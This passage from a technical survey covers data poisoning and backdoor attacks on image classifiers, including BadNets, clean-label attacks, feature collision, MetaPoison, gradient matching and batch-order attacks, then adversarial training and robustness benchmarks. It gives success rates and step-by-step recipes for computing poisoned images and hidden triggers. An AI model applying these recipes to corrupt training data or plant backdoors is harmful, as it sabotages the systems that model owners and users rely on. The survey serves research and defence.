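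| Poison budget | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 96.1% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 96.7% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |

A nine-year-old method with a fixed patch still works nearly every time when the attacker poisons only 0.5% of the training images, which is 250 images on CIFAR-10. Subtler triggers can need many more. One attack in the comparison, whose trigger is a slight reduction in the number of colour levels, succeeded on 98.3% of CIFAR-10 images with 5% of the training set poisoned, but on only 5.1% with 0.5% poisoned.

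Planting a backdoor is easier than keeping it in place. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the poisoned models on a small set of clean images, 2% of the size of the training set, with a method designed to remove backdoors. The BadNets success rate fell to 5.3% or less in every case. Their own attack, which computes a separate trigger for each image, still had success rates between 31.5% and 100%. So knowledge and computation may help the attacker little at first but a good deal later, if the victim takes countermeasures.

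### Backdoors with correct labels

All the triggers so far depend on wrong labels, which are easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank by loss the 50,000 images in a CIFAR-10 training set, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 on average. Anyone checking those 300 will notice an aeroplane labelled "bird".

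The attack hardly works if the attacker avoids changing labels by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. Even with the trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

The reason is the factor p in the gradient. If a picture of a bird has the label "bird" and the model recognises it easily, p is close to zero and the image barely changes the weights, including those that respond to the trigger. In the two-class model, an image with a score of 4 in favour of its label has p = 0.02. With the wrong label, the same image would have p = 0.98 and would change the weights about 55 times as much.

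Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to recognise without making them look mislabelled. They altered each bird image to raise a surrogate model's loss on the label "bird" as far as a perturbation bound allowed, then added the trigger. In effect, they solved the deployment problem on the surrogate and used the resulting adversarial examples as training data. Their bound limits the square root of the sum of squared changes to 300, or about 5 of 255 levels per value if the change is spread evenly over the image. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten classes. All the images they inspected still matched their labels.

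They also tried a generative model that blends an image of the attacker's class slightly towards another class, but this worked less well. They suggest this is because blended images tend to be blurry, so the model can fit them in training with only a weak link between the trigger and the label. That link is too weak to outweigh a sharp image of another class at deployment. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the model can fit the image only by learning a link strong enough to outweigh them. Adding a little random noise made the attack stronger and adding a lot made it weaker, as this explanation predicts.

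To check that the model relies on the trigger, Turner and colleagues measured the loss on the poisoned images during training, with and without the trigger. The loss was as low as on clean images or lower when the trigger was present, but stayed high until the end of training when it was removed.

Details of the training procedure matter more than the simple argument about w₃ suggests. Random crops and flips can cut off a trigger in one corner or move it to the other side, and they made the one-corner version almost useless. With the trigger in all four corners, the attack worked better with crops and flips than without them. The attacker can also use a faint trigger in training and a bold one at deployment. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded on more than 20% of images, the bold one succeeded on practically all. With faint triggers and random crops and flips, the attack needed at least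 300 poisoned images, four times as many as the mislabelled version.

Turner and colleagues assume that their attacker knows the architecture and the training procedure and has data from the same distribution. They also tested a weaker attacker, whose surrogate had a very different architecture and was trained on different images. The attack became somewhat less effective but still clearly beat simply adding triggers to correctly labelled images. More elaborate backdoors, such as Sleeper Agent, rely on a surrogate even more heavily. An attacker who must keep the labels correct therefore needs more images and more knowledge, but can still succeed.

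### Attackers who control more than the data

The formula θ = M(D, s) also helps classify attackers with other powers. A data poisoner changes D. Someone with access to the weights changes θ directly, someone with access to the code changes M, and someone who controls the order of the batches changes part of what the seed normally decides. The last three don't have to alter any training images, so even a perfect inspection of the data would miss them.

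The outside trainer in *BadNets* may set weights by hand, which a data poisoner cannot do directly. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads the backdoored network for US signs, keeps its early layers, and retrains the last ones on clean Swedish signs. The backdoor partly survived, with the new network reaching 74.9% accuracy on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. When they multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before handing the network over, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

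Cinà and colleagues note that an outside trainer can't simply ruin the model's accuracy, because the user would catch this when validating the model before accepting it. But the user never learns what data the trainer used. Apart from joint training by many parties, Vassilev and colleagues see attacks on the weights mainly in the supply chain, where a supplier tampers with a model before others build on it.

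An attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues consider this a particular danger when training is outsourced. For example, altered code could add the trigger and change the label as it loads each image into memory. The files on disk would stay clean, but the effect on the weights would be the same as in *BadNets*.

**Batch order.** The least intrusive of these attackers leaves images, labels and learning rule alone and changes only the order in which the model meets the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) explains why that can matter. Suppose training takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B. The second gradient is taken at a point that the first step has already moved, which gives approximately

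w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A,

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point w₀, η is the learning rate, and H_B is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B. The middle term is the same in either order. In the last term A and B change places when the order does, and over thousands of steps an attacker can choose orders that make such terms add up in a harmful direction.

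Two steps are enough to show the effect in the two-number model. The model starts at (0, 0), both training images stay clean, and training takes one step on each image in turn instead of a single step on both. The target, (1, 1.9), ends with a score of about −0.05 if (0.2, 1) comes first and about +0.15 if (2, 0) comes first, so the order alone decides its label.

The attacker in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* doesn't need the victim's weights. It trains a surrogate alongside the victim's model, on the same batches, and uses the surrogate's losses to decide what data to send next. These losses were close enough to the victim's for attacks on both integrity and availability, and the attacks worked as well with the surrogate as with white-box access.

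## How a white-box attacker computes poisoned images

In the two-number example, a line of algebra gave the best change to the training image because training took a single step from a known start. A full run on CIFAR-10 takes thousands of steps, and the attacker may have over a million pixel values to choose. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published three approximations that make the problem manageable: feature collision, unrolling and gradient matching. Work from 2025 and 2026 made the exact calculation practical for whole training runs. It also showed that the earlier attacks' success rates vary widely between targets, which is not visible in the averages.

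### The two-level problem

Let the training set contain N images x₁, …, x_N with labels y₁, …, y_N, and let the attacker alter the first P of them. The change to image i is δᵢ, and Δ stands for all the changes together. The loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with label y is ℓ(x, y; θ). As before, x* is the target image and y* is the label the attacker wants for it. Geiping and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

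minimise ℓ(x*, y*; θ(Δ)) over Δ,

where θ(Δ) is the θ that minimises (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ),

with no entry of any δᵢ larger than ε in size, and δᵢ = 0 for every i above P.

The first line contains the adversarial loss, and the second contains the ordinary training loss. The attacker uses a loss because it changes gradually with the pixels, so the attacker can work out how to improve a failed attempt. This wouldn't be possible with the label alone, which either flips or doesn't. The second line is an idealisation, because many different sets of weights fit a deep network's training data equally well.

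To improve the poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how the adversarial loss responds to each poisoned pixel. That depends on how the finished weights respond to the pixel, which is the hard part. If training takes the steps θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ, where gₜ is the gradient of the loss on batch t, then the response of the weights follows the rule

dθₜ₊₁/dΔ = (I − ηHₜ) dθₜ/dΔ − η ∂gₜ/∂Δ.

Here Hₜ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on that batch, and I is the identity matrix. The last term is the direct effect of the poisoned pixels on step t. The term before it carries forward their effect on all earlier steps. An exact calculation therefore has to cover the entire training run and use the weights from every step. Standard software for computing gradients also stores the intermediate results of every operation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing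 ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that storing all of this would take terabytes even for a run on MNIST.

The difficulty doesn't arise for simple models whose training loss is shaped like a single bowl, such as logistic regression and the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin. The weights at the bottom of the bowl satisfy a known set of equations. An attacker can differentiate these equations to find how the weights change when a training point changes, regardless of the path training took. Geiping and colleagues credit Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) with a direct solution for support vector machines, and Demontis and colleagues (2019) with one for logistic regression.

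Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to poison neural networks in 2017 by tracing the gradient backwards through the training steps. According to *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020), they went back 60 to 200 steps for deep networks. The attack worked on simple models but not on deep ones, and Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that neural networks were more resilient to poisoning than other learning algorithms. Attacks over the next three years suggest that the obstacle was the method of calculation rather than any special resistance in the networks.

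### Feature collision

Suppose that the victim downloads a network and trains only its last layer, and let φ(x) be the list of features that the frozen layers compute for an image x. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed an attack for this case. Their attacker knows the network and its weights, but not the training data. The attacker takes a base image b from the class y* and computes a poisoned image

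p = the x that minimises ‖φ(x) − φ(x*)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term pulls the features of the poisoned image p towards those of the target, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the base image b. β sets the balance between them. The algorithm starts at b and alternates between a gradient step that reduces the distance to the target in feature space and a step part of the way back towards b.

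An image affects the gradient of the loss for the last layer only through its features and label. If p has the same features as the target and carries the label y*, training on p therefore affects the last layer exactly as training on the target with the wrong label y* would. This gives the attacker the effect of mislabeling the target, which the clean-label rule forbids, using an image whose label still looks correct to a person.

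Shafahi and colleagues tested this attack on Inception-v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They retrained its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. They then targeted 1,099 test images, one at a time, adding a single poisoned image in each trial. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label, and average accuracy on the test images fell only from 99.5% to 99.3%. The success rate stayed at 100% when each pixel value could change by at most 2 levels. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

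This task is unusually favorable to the attacker because the last layer has 2,048 trainable weights and the training set has only 1,801 images, so the layer can fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues caution that a 100% success rate is not possible in general for this kind of training.

The same attack fails when the victim retrains all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned frog, meant to get an aeroplane classified as a frog, to the training data of a small CIFAR-10 network that started from pretrained weights. The boundary between the classes barely moved, whereas in the dog-and-fish test the poison had rotated it by 23 degrees on average. Instead, the early layers changed until the poisoned frog's features again lay among those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed where they were. The attack had exploited a flaw in the early layers,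 which training on the poison with its correct label repaired.

Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into 50 base images at 30% opacity before optimising them, to stop training from separating the poison from the target. With poisoned dogs and a target bird, about 60% of attacks succeeded. With poisoned frogs and target aeroplanes, the rate was 53% for random targets and 70% for the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified correctly with the least confidence. This threat model is much looser than the one in the opening table, which limits each pixel's change to 16 levels, because blending at 30% opacity changes a pixel by 30 levels wherever the two images differ by 100.

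Two refinements use several poisoned images together. The convex polytope attack (Zhu and colleagues, 2019) chooses poisons whose features span a shape that contains the target's features. If a linear last layer gives the label y* to every corner of this shape, it must also give it to every point inside. The bullseye attack (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2020) puts the target at the centre by making the average of the poisons' features match the target's, which leaves some room for error if the features shift a little. It is also much quicker than the convex polytope attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed 100 seconds for a bullseye attack on one graphics processor, 40 seconds for a plain feature collision, and more than an hour for a convex polytope.

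### Following a few steps of training

Huang and colleagues returned to the bilevel problem, but simulated only a short stretch of training. Starting from some weights θ₀, they take two steps on the clean and poisoned data together,

θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇L(θ₀, Δ),

θ₂ = θ₁ − η∇L(θ₁, Δ),

where L is the training loss. They then change the poisoned pixels in whatever direction lowers the adversarial loss at θ₂. This is called unrolling, because the calculation writes out the training steps one after another and takes the gradient back through them.

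Two steps can be enough even though the victim will take thousands. Huang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under mild conditions, the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the first few capture most of the gradient. Numerical errors also grow with each further step. A longer, more accurate calculation would closely follow one particular training run, but the victim's run will start from different weights and process the images in a different order.

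That last problem was serious even with short runs. Poison computed on one surrogate network worked on that network at that moment in its training, but failed to steer new ones. Huang and colleagues therefore used 24 surrogates at once, each at a different stage of training, from untrained to nearly finished. They changed the poison 60 times, averaging the adversarial loss over all 24 surrogates before each change. After each change, every surrogate trained for another epoch (one pass through the training set), and any that had reached the final epoch restarted from new random weights. As a result, the poison had to work at any stage of training and from many starting points.

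MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. Huang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels per pixel value, plus a slight shift in colours. When they poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. ResNet20 labelled the target birds as dogs 72% of the time, and occasionally a single altered dog image was enough. Feature collision never succeeded in the same tests, whatever the proportion of poisoned images. When the victim only fine-tuned a pretrained network, about 25 poisoned images (0.05% of the training set) raised MetaPoison's success rate to 100%.

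The poisoned images did not lie near the target in feature space, so the attack must work by something other than feature collision. Huang and colleagues think the mechanism is hard for people to interpret.

Because unrolling works with any adversarial loss, the attacker can choose other goals. In one test, Huang and colleagues poisoned images of birds so that the network would no longer recognise one particular bird, and did the same for aeroplanes. With a budget of 10%, the attack succeeded on 100% of attempts for birds and 95% for aeroplanes, counting any wrong label as a success. A person might use this kind of attack to avoid later identification by submitting altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system. In another test, they spread the poison evenly over all ten classes, again with a budget of 10%, and the target bird received the intended label 40–50% of the time.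 This variant could help an attacker who cannot alter enough images in any one class.

### Gradient matching

Unrolling just one step, and approximating its effect, leads to a cheaper method. Let g* be the gradient of the adversarial loss at the current weights, and let g be the gradient of the training loss. If the victim takes one small step, the adversarial loss changes by approximately

−η⟨g*, g⟩,

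where ⟨g*, g⟩ is the inner product, obtained by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The loss falls when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The clean images contribute a fixed amount to g, so the attacker can work on the contribution of the poisoned images alone and does not need to simulate any training.

Geiping and colleagues arrive at the same place from the forbidden shortcut of inserting the mislabelled target. If the attacker can't insert that image, they can still imitate its gradient. Matching the gradient exactly at all stages of training is out of reach, because gradients vary enormously in length over a run, so Geiping and colleagues match only the direction. Let g_P be the summed gradient of the P poisoned images. They minimise

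B(Δ) = 1 − ⟨g*, g_P⟩ / (‖g*‖ ‖g_P‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the two-number example, changing the training image from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5) raises this cosine from 0.45 to 0.65.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. Take one network already trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
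2. Compute g*, the gradient for the target image with the label y*.
3. Choose P training images that already have the label y*, and give each a random perturbation within the bound.
4. Apply random crops and flips to the poisoned images, compute g_P, and find how B responds to each pixel.
5. Adjust every pixel to lower B, and cut back any change that exceeds ε.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until there have been 250 adjustments.
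7. Start again from new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the set with the lowest B.

Feature collision also indirectly matches gradients, but only those of the last layer. Gradient matching covers the weights of all layers, so changes to the early layers during training are not enough to undo the attack. For small and especially for thin networks, Geiping and colleagues found that minimising the squared distance between the gradients made a stronger attack than maximising their cosine similarity.

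### Why matching at one set of weights can be enough

The attacker matches the gradients at a single set of weights, whereas the victim's training will pass through thousands of others. Geiping and colleagues prove a conditional result about this. Suppose that the adversarial loss has a lower limit and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most C as the weights move. A training step then lowers the adversarial loss if

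ηC < cos(g*, g) × ‖g*‖ / ‖g‖.

(The printed proposition inverts the ratio of the two lengths, but its proof uses this form.) So the cosine must be positive and the learning rate small enough. If the cosine also stays above a fixed positive number after some step, g* shrinks towards zero. The victim, while only trying to fit the training data, then reaches a point where the adversarial loss is flat.

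The attacker's loss can still be high at a level point, so the result does not guarantee that the label flips. The bigger assumption is that g* stays aligned throughout training with g, the gradient of the whole training loss, even though the poisoned images contribute only a small part of g. In the two-number example, the cosine between g* and g is −0.04 with clean data and +0.19 with the poison, which is enough to change the target's label. Geiping and colleagues measured the same cosine while training a ResNet-18, a standard network with 18 layers. It was positive early on with or without poison. Later it turned negative in the clean run, so ordinary training pushed the network away from the attacker's label, but it stayed positive to the end in the poisoned run.

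The perturbation bound affects how well the alignment carries over to other weights. Without a bound, the best poison is the target image itself, because its gradient matches g* at every set of weights. Under a tight bound, the attacker has to find small changes that align the gradients on the surrogate, and these may not work at other weights.

### Success rates and costs

Geiping and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1%. For the bullseye attack and Poison Frogs, they used Geiping et al.'s procedure with each attack's objective, so differences between the first three rows of the table come only from the objective. They ran MetaPoison with its own full procedure.

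| Attack | Six-layer network, ε = 32 | ResNet-18, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Poison Frogs | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% (with ε = 16) | 42.50% |

The standard errors are sizeable (3.9 percentage points for gradient matching on ResNet-18 and 8.3 for MetaPoison) but far too small to explain the gaps in that column. The collision methods do reasonably well on the shallow network but almost always fail on the deeper one, where training has more layers to undo a collision. In a separate benchmark with 100 fixed cases and a tighter bound of 8, gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, while Poison Frogs and the convex polytope attack both had a 0% success rate.

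Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8. In their ImageNet experiments, they trained only one network per case and usually tested ten cases, so the 80% probably means eight successes in ten. The poisoned images all come from the class y*, and Huang and colleagues observe that a single class makes up only 0.1% of a balanced dataset with 1,000 classes. A budget of 0.05% therefore covers about half the training images in y*.

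The methods differ most in how much computation they need. Huang and colleagues report that theirs takes six hours on one graphics processor to make 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. They count 5,760 forward and backward passes through a network for each poisoned image, compared with 12,000 for Poison Frogs, and conclude that the two need about the same computation if the training of the surrogates is ignored. Geiping and colleagues give a higher figure for this method, roughly 8,900 epochs for the whole attack, because each unrolled step involves the clean data as well as the poison and so takes about as much computation as an epoch of normal training. They estimate that preparing poison for ImageNet this way would take over 500 days on one processor. Gradient matching took less than four hours. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) still describes gradient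 matching as computationally demanding, because each finished poison works only on its pre-selected target.

### Easy and hard targets

The attacks described so far date from 2018 to 2020, and their success rates are averages over randomly chosen targets. Xu and colleagues measured how much success varies from one attack to another. Assuming a white-box attacker, they aimed gradient matching at the first 100 aeroplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, tried each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight networks for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded on all eight networks, while 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

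Xu and colleagues can partly predict which targets will be hard without running an attack. They train 100 networks on clean data for 40 epochs each and measure how often the test image is classified correctly across all networks and epochs, which they call its ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). Networks learn an image with a high EPA early and rarely get it wrong afterwards. Among the aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 images with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. The network's confidence at the end of training predicts difficulty much less well, because it can be almost total for both easy and hard targets.

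The difference grows as the budget shrinks. For target images of dogs, which are easy to poison, the results were:

| Poison budget | Dogs with high EPA | Dogs with low EPA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, EPA's correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it separates the extremes much better than it ranks the images in between. On TinyImageNet, it did not predict difficulty consistently. Xu and colleagues attribute this to poorly fitted networks, since each class has only 500 training images. A clean network already misclassifies some low-EPA targets. For a later comparison, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and label because the clean network already gave the attacker's label. If the 93.83% includes such cases,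 it overstates the poison's effect.

Because EPA ignores the attacker's label, Xu and colleagues propose a second measure. They start from a clean network and take one step along the gradient that favours the label y* for the target. The poisoning distance is the length of the shortest step that produces that label. Computing it requires only the trained weights, and it helps show which wrong labels are easy to produce for a given image. An attacker could use it as easily as a defender, to pick the most promising combination of image and label before computing any poison.

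Averaging over targets also affects comparisons between attacks. On a VGG-13 network, with "bird" as the attacker's label, the bullseye attack never succeeded on targets with high or medium EPA but succeeded 65.6% of the time on those with low EPA. Gradient matching ranged from 21.9% on the hardest targets to 100% on the easiest. An attack's average success rate may therefore understate or overstate the threat to a particular image.

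### Backdoors from the same calculations

An attacker who wants a backdoor can use these methods with small changes. The hidden-trigger attack (Saha and colleagues, 2019) is a form of feature collision. The attacker makes the poisoned images match the features of pictures that contain the trigger, φ(T(x)), instead of the features of one target, while keeping them looking like ordinary members of the class y*. The trigger first appears at deployment, so inspecting the training images cannot reveal it. Sleeper Agent does the same with gradient matching, as *Checkerboard* (2026) explains. The natural choice for g* is then an average over many pictures with the trigger, all labelled y*, so that the poison does not depend on any one of them.

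The hidden-trigger attack has the same weakness as other collision attacks. In the benchmark with a budget of 1% and a bound of 8, it failed in all 100 cases against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. This weakness is the main reason to prefer gradient matching when the victim does not start from a frozen feature extractor.

Recent work tries to avoid simulating or imitating training. *Checkerboard* derives its trigger from a formula that gives the exact solution of an optimisation problem based on standard assumptions about the statistics of natural images, so the attacker needs no surrogate or training data. Fixed triggers usually work poorly on correctly labelled images, and the formula is meant to overcome this even with a small budget.

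Wang and colleagues, whose attack relabels its poisoned images, replace the victim's training with an assumption. They suppose that the victim ends up with the best possible classifier for the poisoned data. At any image x, this classifier assigns the attacker's label the probability

[(1 − ρ) p(x) q(x) + ρ p̃(x)] / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ p̃(x)],

where ρ is the poison budget, p(x) and p̃(x) are the densities of clean and triggered images at x, and q(x) is the probability that a clean classifier would give to the attacker's label. With a budget of 1% and q(x) close to zero, the result passes 50% where triggered images are more than 99 times as dense as clean ones. The attacker should therefore design the trigger to move images into regions where clean images are rare. This is again a two-level problem, but the inner level estimates the ratio of the densities instead of training a classifier.

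### Availability attacks and exact gradients

With a small budget, an availability attack is much harder than a targeted one, because the poison has to outweigh the clean images everywhere instead of only around one target. Engstrom and colleagues report that the best earlier availability attack lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 92% to 91%.

Engstrom and colleagues lowered accuracy to 78% by computing exact gradients through the whole training run. Their attacker knows D and M and may replace a small fraction of the examples, but does not see the test images.

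The REPLAY algorithm saves memory by storing the weights at only some training steps. When the backward calculation needs weights that were not stored, REPLAY repeats the training from the nearest earlier snapshot. With T training steps and a user-chosen branching number k, it keeps on the order of k log_k T snapshots, and each gradient takes as much computation as 1 + log_k T training runs. For the 15,600 steps of the CIFAR-10 example and k = 25, that is about 75 snapshots and four training runs per gradient. Repeating part of the training gives the same weights only if the batch order, the crops and every other random choice stay fixed, so the gradient is exact for one seed.

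The exact gradients were of little use with ordinary training routines. They were often infinite, and following them did not improve the result, because tiny changes to the training images had erratic effects on the finished network. This supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion that long unrolled calculations distort the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues solved the problem by changing the training routine. They used wider networks, a smaller final output, and layers that rescale values before the nonlinear steps rather than after. These changes made the finished network respond more smoothly to its data but slightly reduced its accuracy. An outside poisoner can't impose them on a victim. The poisoner could apply them to a surrogate, but the poison would then have to work on a victim network trained without them.

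*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) pursues the same goal with a different solver, which uses an approximation to the matrix of second derivatives. The attacker trains a generator network that turns random noise into poisoned examples, instead of adjusting each pixel separately. The victim models are still small: logistic regression and a simple network on MNIST, and a network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10.

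Other availability attacks accept a far larger budget and alter every image, or nearly every image, in the training set. The usual setting for unlearnable examples, which Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a person who wants to publish photographs without letting anyone train a useful model on them. The perturbation lowers the loss on each image, through the problem

minimise Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ) over both θ and Δ.

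Here the two levels have the same objective, so the attacker can alternate between training a surrogate and adjusting the images. The method exploits the same factor p that weakens triggers on correctly labelled images. If a faint pattern is already enough to predict the label "bird", the network learns almost nothing from the bird itself. It then performs badly on clean photographs because they lack the pattern.

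Fowl and colleagues showed in the same year that ordinary adversarial examples can also serve as poison. The attacker alters a picture of a bird until a surrogate model classifies it as a dog, but keeps the label "bird". A network trained on many such pictures learns to associate dog-like features with the label "bird", and then labels real dogs as birds.

Both methods work only if the trainer has almost no clean data. If the trainer has enough unaltered photographs of birds from other sources, the network can learn what a bird looks like from those. Someone who controls a whole dataset before releasing it can poison nearly all of it, but an outsider who contributes a few hundred images to a collection of 50,000 cannot.

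## When the trainer is the attacker: adversarial training

Adversarial training, like Fowl and colleagues' poisoning attack, uses correctly labelled images that have been altered to fool a network. Fowl and colleagues' attacker alters each image once, so the victim's network trains on the same altered image in every pass. In adversarial training, the trainer computes new alterations at every step against the network's current weights, so the network has no fixed pattern to learn to associate with the label.

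### The objective and the two attacks

Let ℓ(x, y; θ) again be the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with the correct label y. Adversarial training tries to solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ],

where the average is over the training images and no entry of δ may be larger than ε. The inner maximum is the worst an attacker could do to one image within the bound, and the outer minimum looks for weights that make even this worst case harmless. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, credit this min-max form to Madry and colleagues.

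In the poisoner's two-level problem, the attacker chooses the images first and the victim then trains on them. Adversarial training reverses this order by setting the weights first and then computing the attack against them. Unlearnable examples use nearly the same formula as adversarial training but replace the inner maximum with a minimum, because their maker wants the network to learn little from each image, while the adversarial trainer wants it to learn more.

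Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it. The cheapest approximation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y; θ)).

The gradient ∇ₓℓ has one entry per pixel value, and the sign function keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. With ε = 8, a red value of 100 becomes either 108 or 92, whichever raises the loss. Kurakin and colleagues explain that these changes maximize the loss exactly if it is a linear function of the pixels, and are otherwise only a guess at the maximum.

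In the two-number model from earlier, FGSM does find the worst case, because the score is a weighted sum. After the clean training step, the weights are (−0.9, 0.5). The image (0.2, 1), labeled +1, scores +0.32. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes it to (0.3, 0.9), which scores +0.18, so the loss rises from 0.55 to 0.61. If the trainer alters both training images this way and takes one step of size 1 on them, the weights become about (−1.07, 0.89). The altered image then scores +0.48, and its loss falls to 0.48.

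For a deep network the loss is curved, and a long step in the initial direction can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes the rule as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓℓ(xᵗ, y; θ))),

where α is the step size and Π brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original image back to the limit. The starting point x⁰ is the original image plus random noise within the bound. An earlier method, the basic iterative method, was the same except that it started from the image itself. Kurakin and colleagues report that the random start makes the attack significantly stronger, and complain that the name is confusing, since "projected gradient descent" already meant a general method of optimisation. The attack also climbs the loss instead of descending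 it.

### One training step, in order

With a bound of 8 levels, steps of 2 levels and ten repetitions, one step of adversarial training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images with their correct labels, and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
3. Hold the weights still and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
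4. Move each pixel value 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss, then pull back any value that is now more than 8 levels from the original or outside the range 0–255.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been ten moves.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and take one ordinary training step.
7. Throw the altered images away.

Durgule trains on the average of the clean loss and the adversarial loss, while other trainers use only the altered images. Durgule's attack makes 20 moves per image, each a quarter of the bound.

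The attack is fully white-box because the trainer has the weights at every step, which almost no outside poisoner has. Computing the gradient with respect to the pixels also takes little extra programming. To update the weights, the software already works backwards through the network from the loss to the first layer, and it only has to continue one step further to reach the pixels.

The attack is digital for practical reasons. In the CIFAR-10 runs described earlier, with 40 passes over 50,000 images, the trainer would need two million altered images, and would change each of them ten times. A graphics processor can do this to arrays in its memory, but nobody could print and photograph two million pictures while the training waits. (Trainers who worry about stickers on real objects usually paste simulated ones into the image, which is again a digital change.)

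### How robust the models are

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attack can change each one within the bound. Its value depends on how strong the attack is. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. If someone finds a stronger attack on a particular model, the leaderboard also records the lower accuracy.

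The CIFAR-10 rows below come from RobustBench as of April 2026. The ImageNet rows come from the list of downloadable models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with the RobustBench software. That list leaves out some models on the full leaderboard.

| Model | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
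| WideResNet-34-10, PGD training (2018) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| PreActResNet-18, one-step training (2020) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 83.34% | 43.21% |
| WideResNet-94-16, best entry (2024) | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | ImageNet, ε = 4 | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training (2020) | ImageNet, ε = 4 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| Swin-L, best in the list | ImageNet, ε = 4 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

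Without adversarial training, a white-box attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels succeeds on every image. Against the best defended CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, the attacker can still turn about one in five correct answers into errors. Most practitioners would end up with a less robust model, since the leaderboard's 98 defended models average only about 53% accuracy under attack.

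Larger models and more data account for much of the progress since 2018. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a model with a billion weights, trained on a billion images, that reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The model is not in Croce and colleagues' list.

### What the robustness costs

The two ResNet-50 rows show the loss of clean accuracy most directly because they share an architecture. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 12.5 percentage points. The top CIFAR-10 entry is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network in the table, but it is a much larger network and its trainers used 300 million additional synthetic images.

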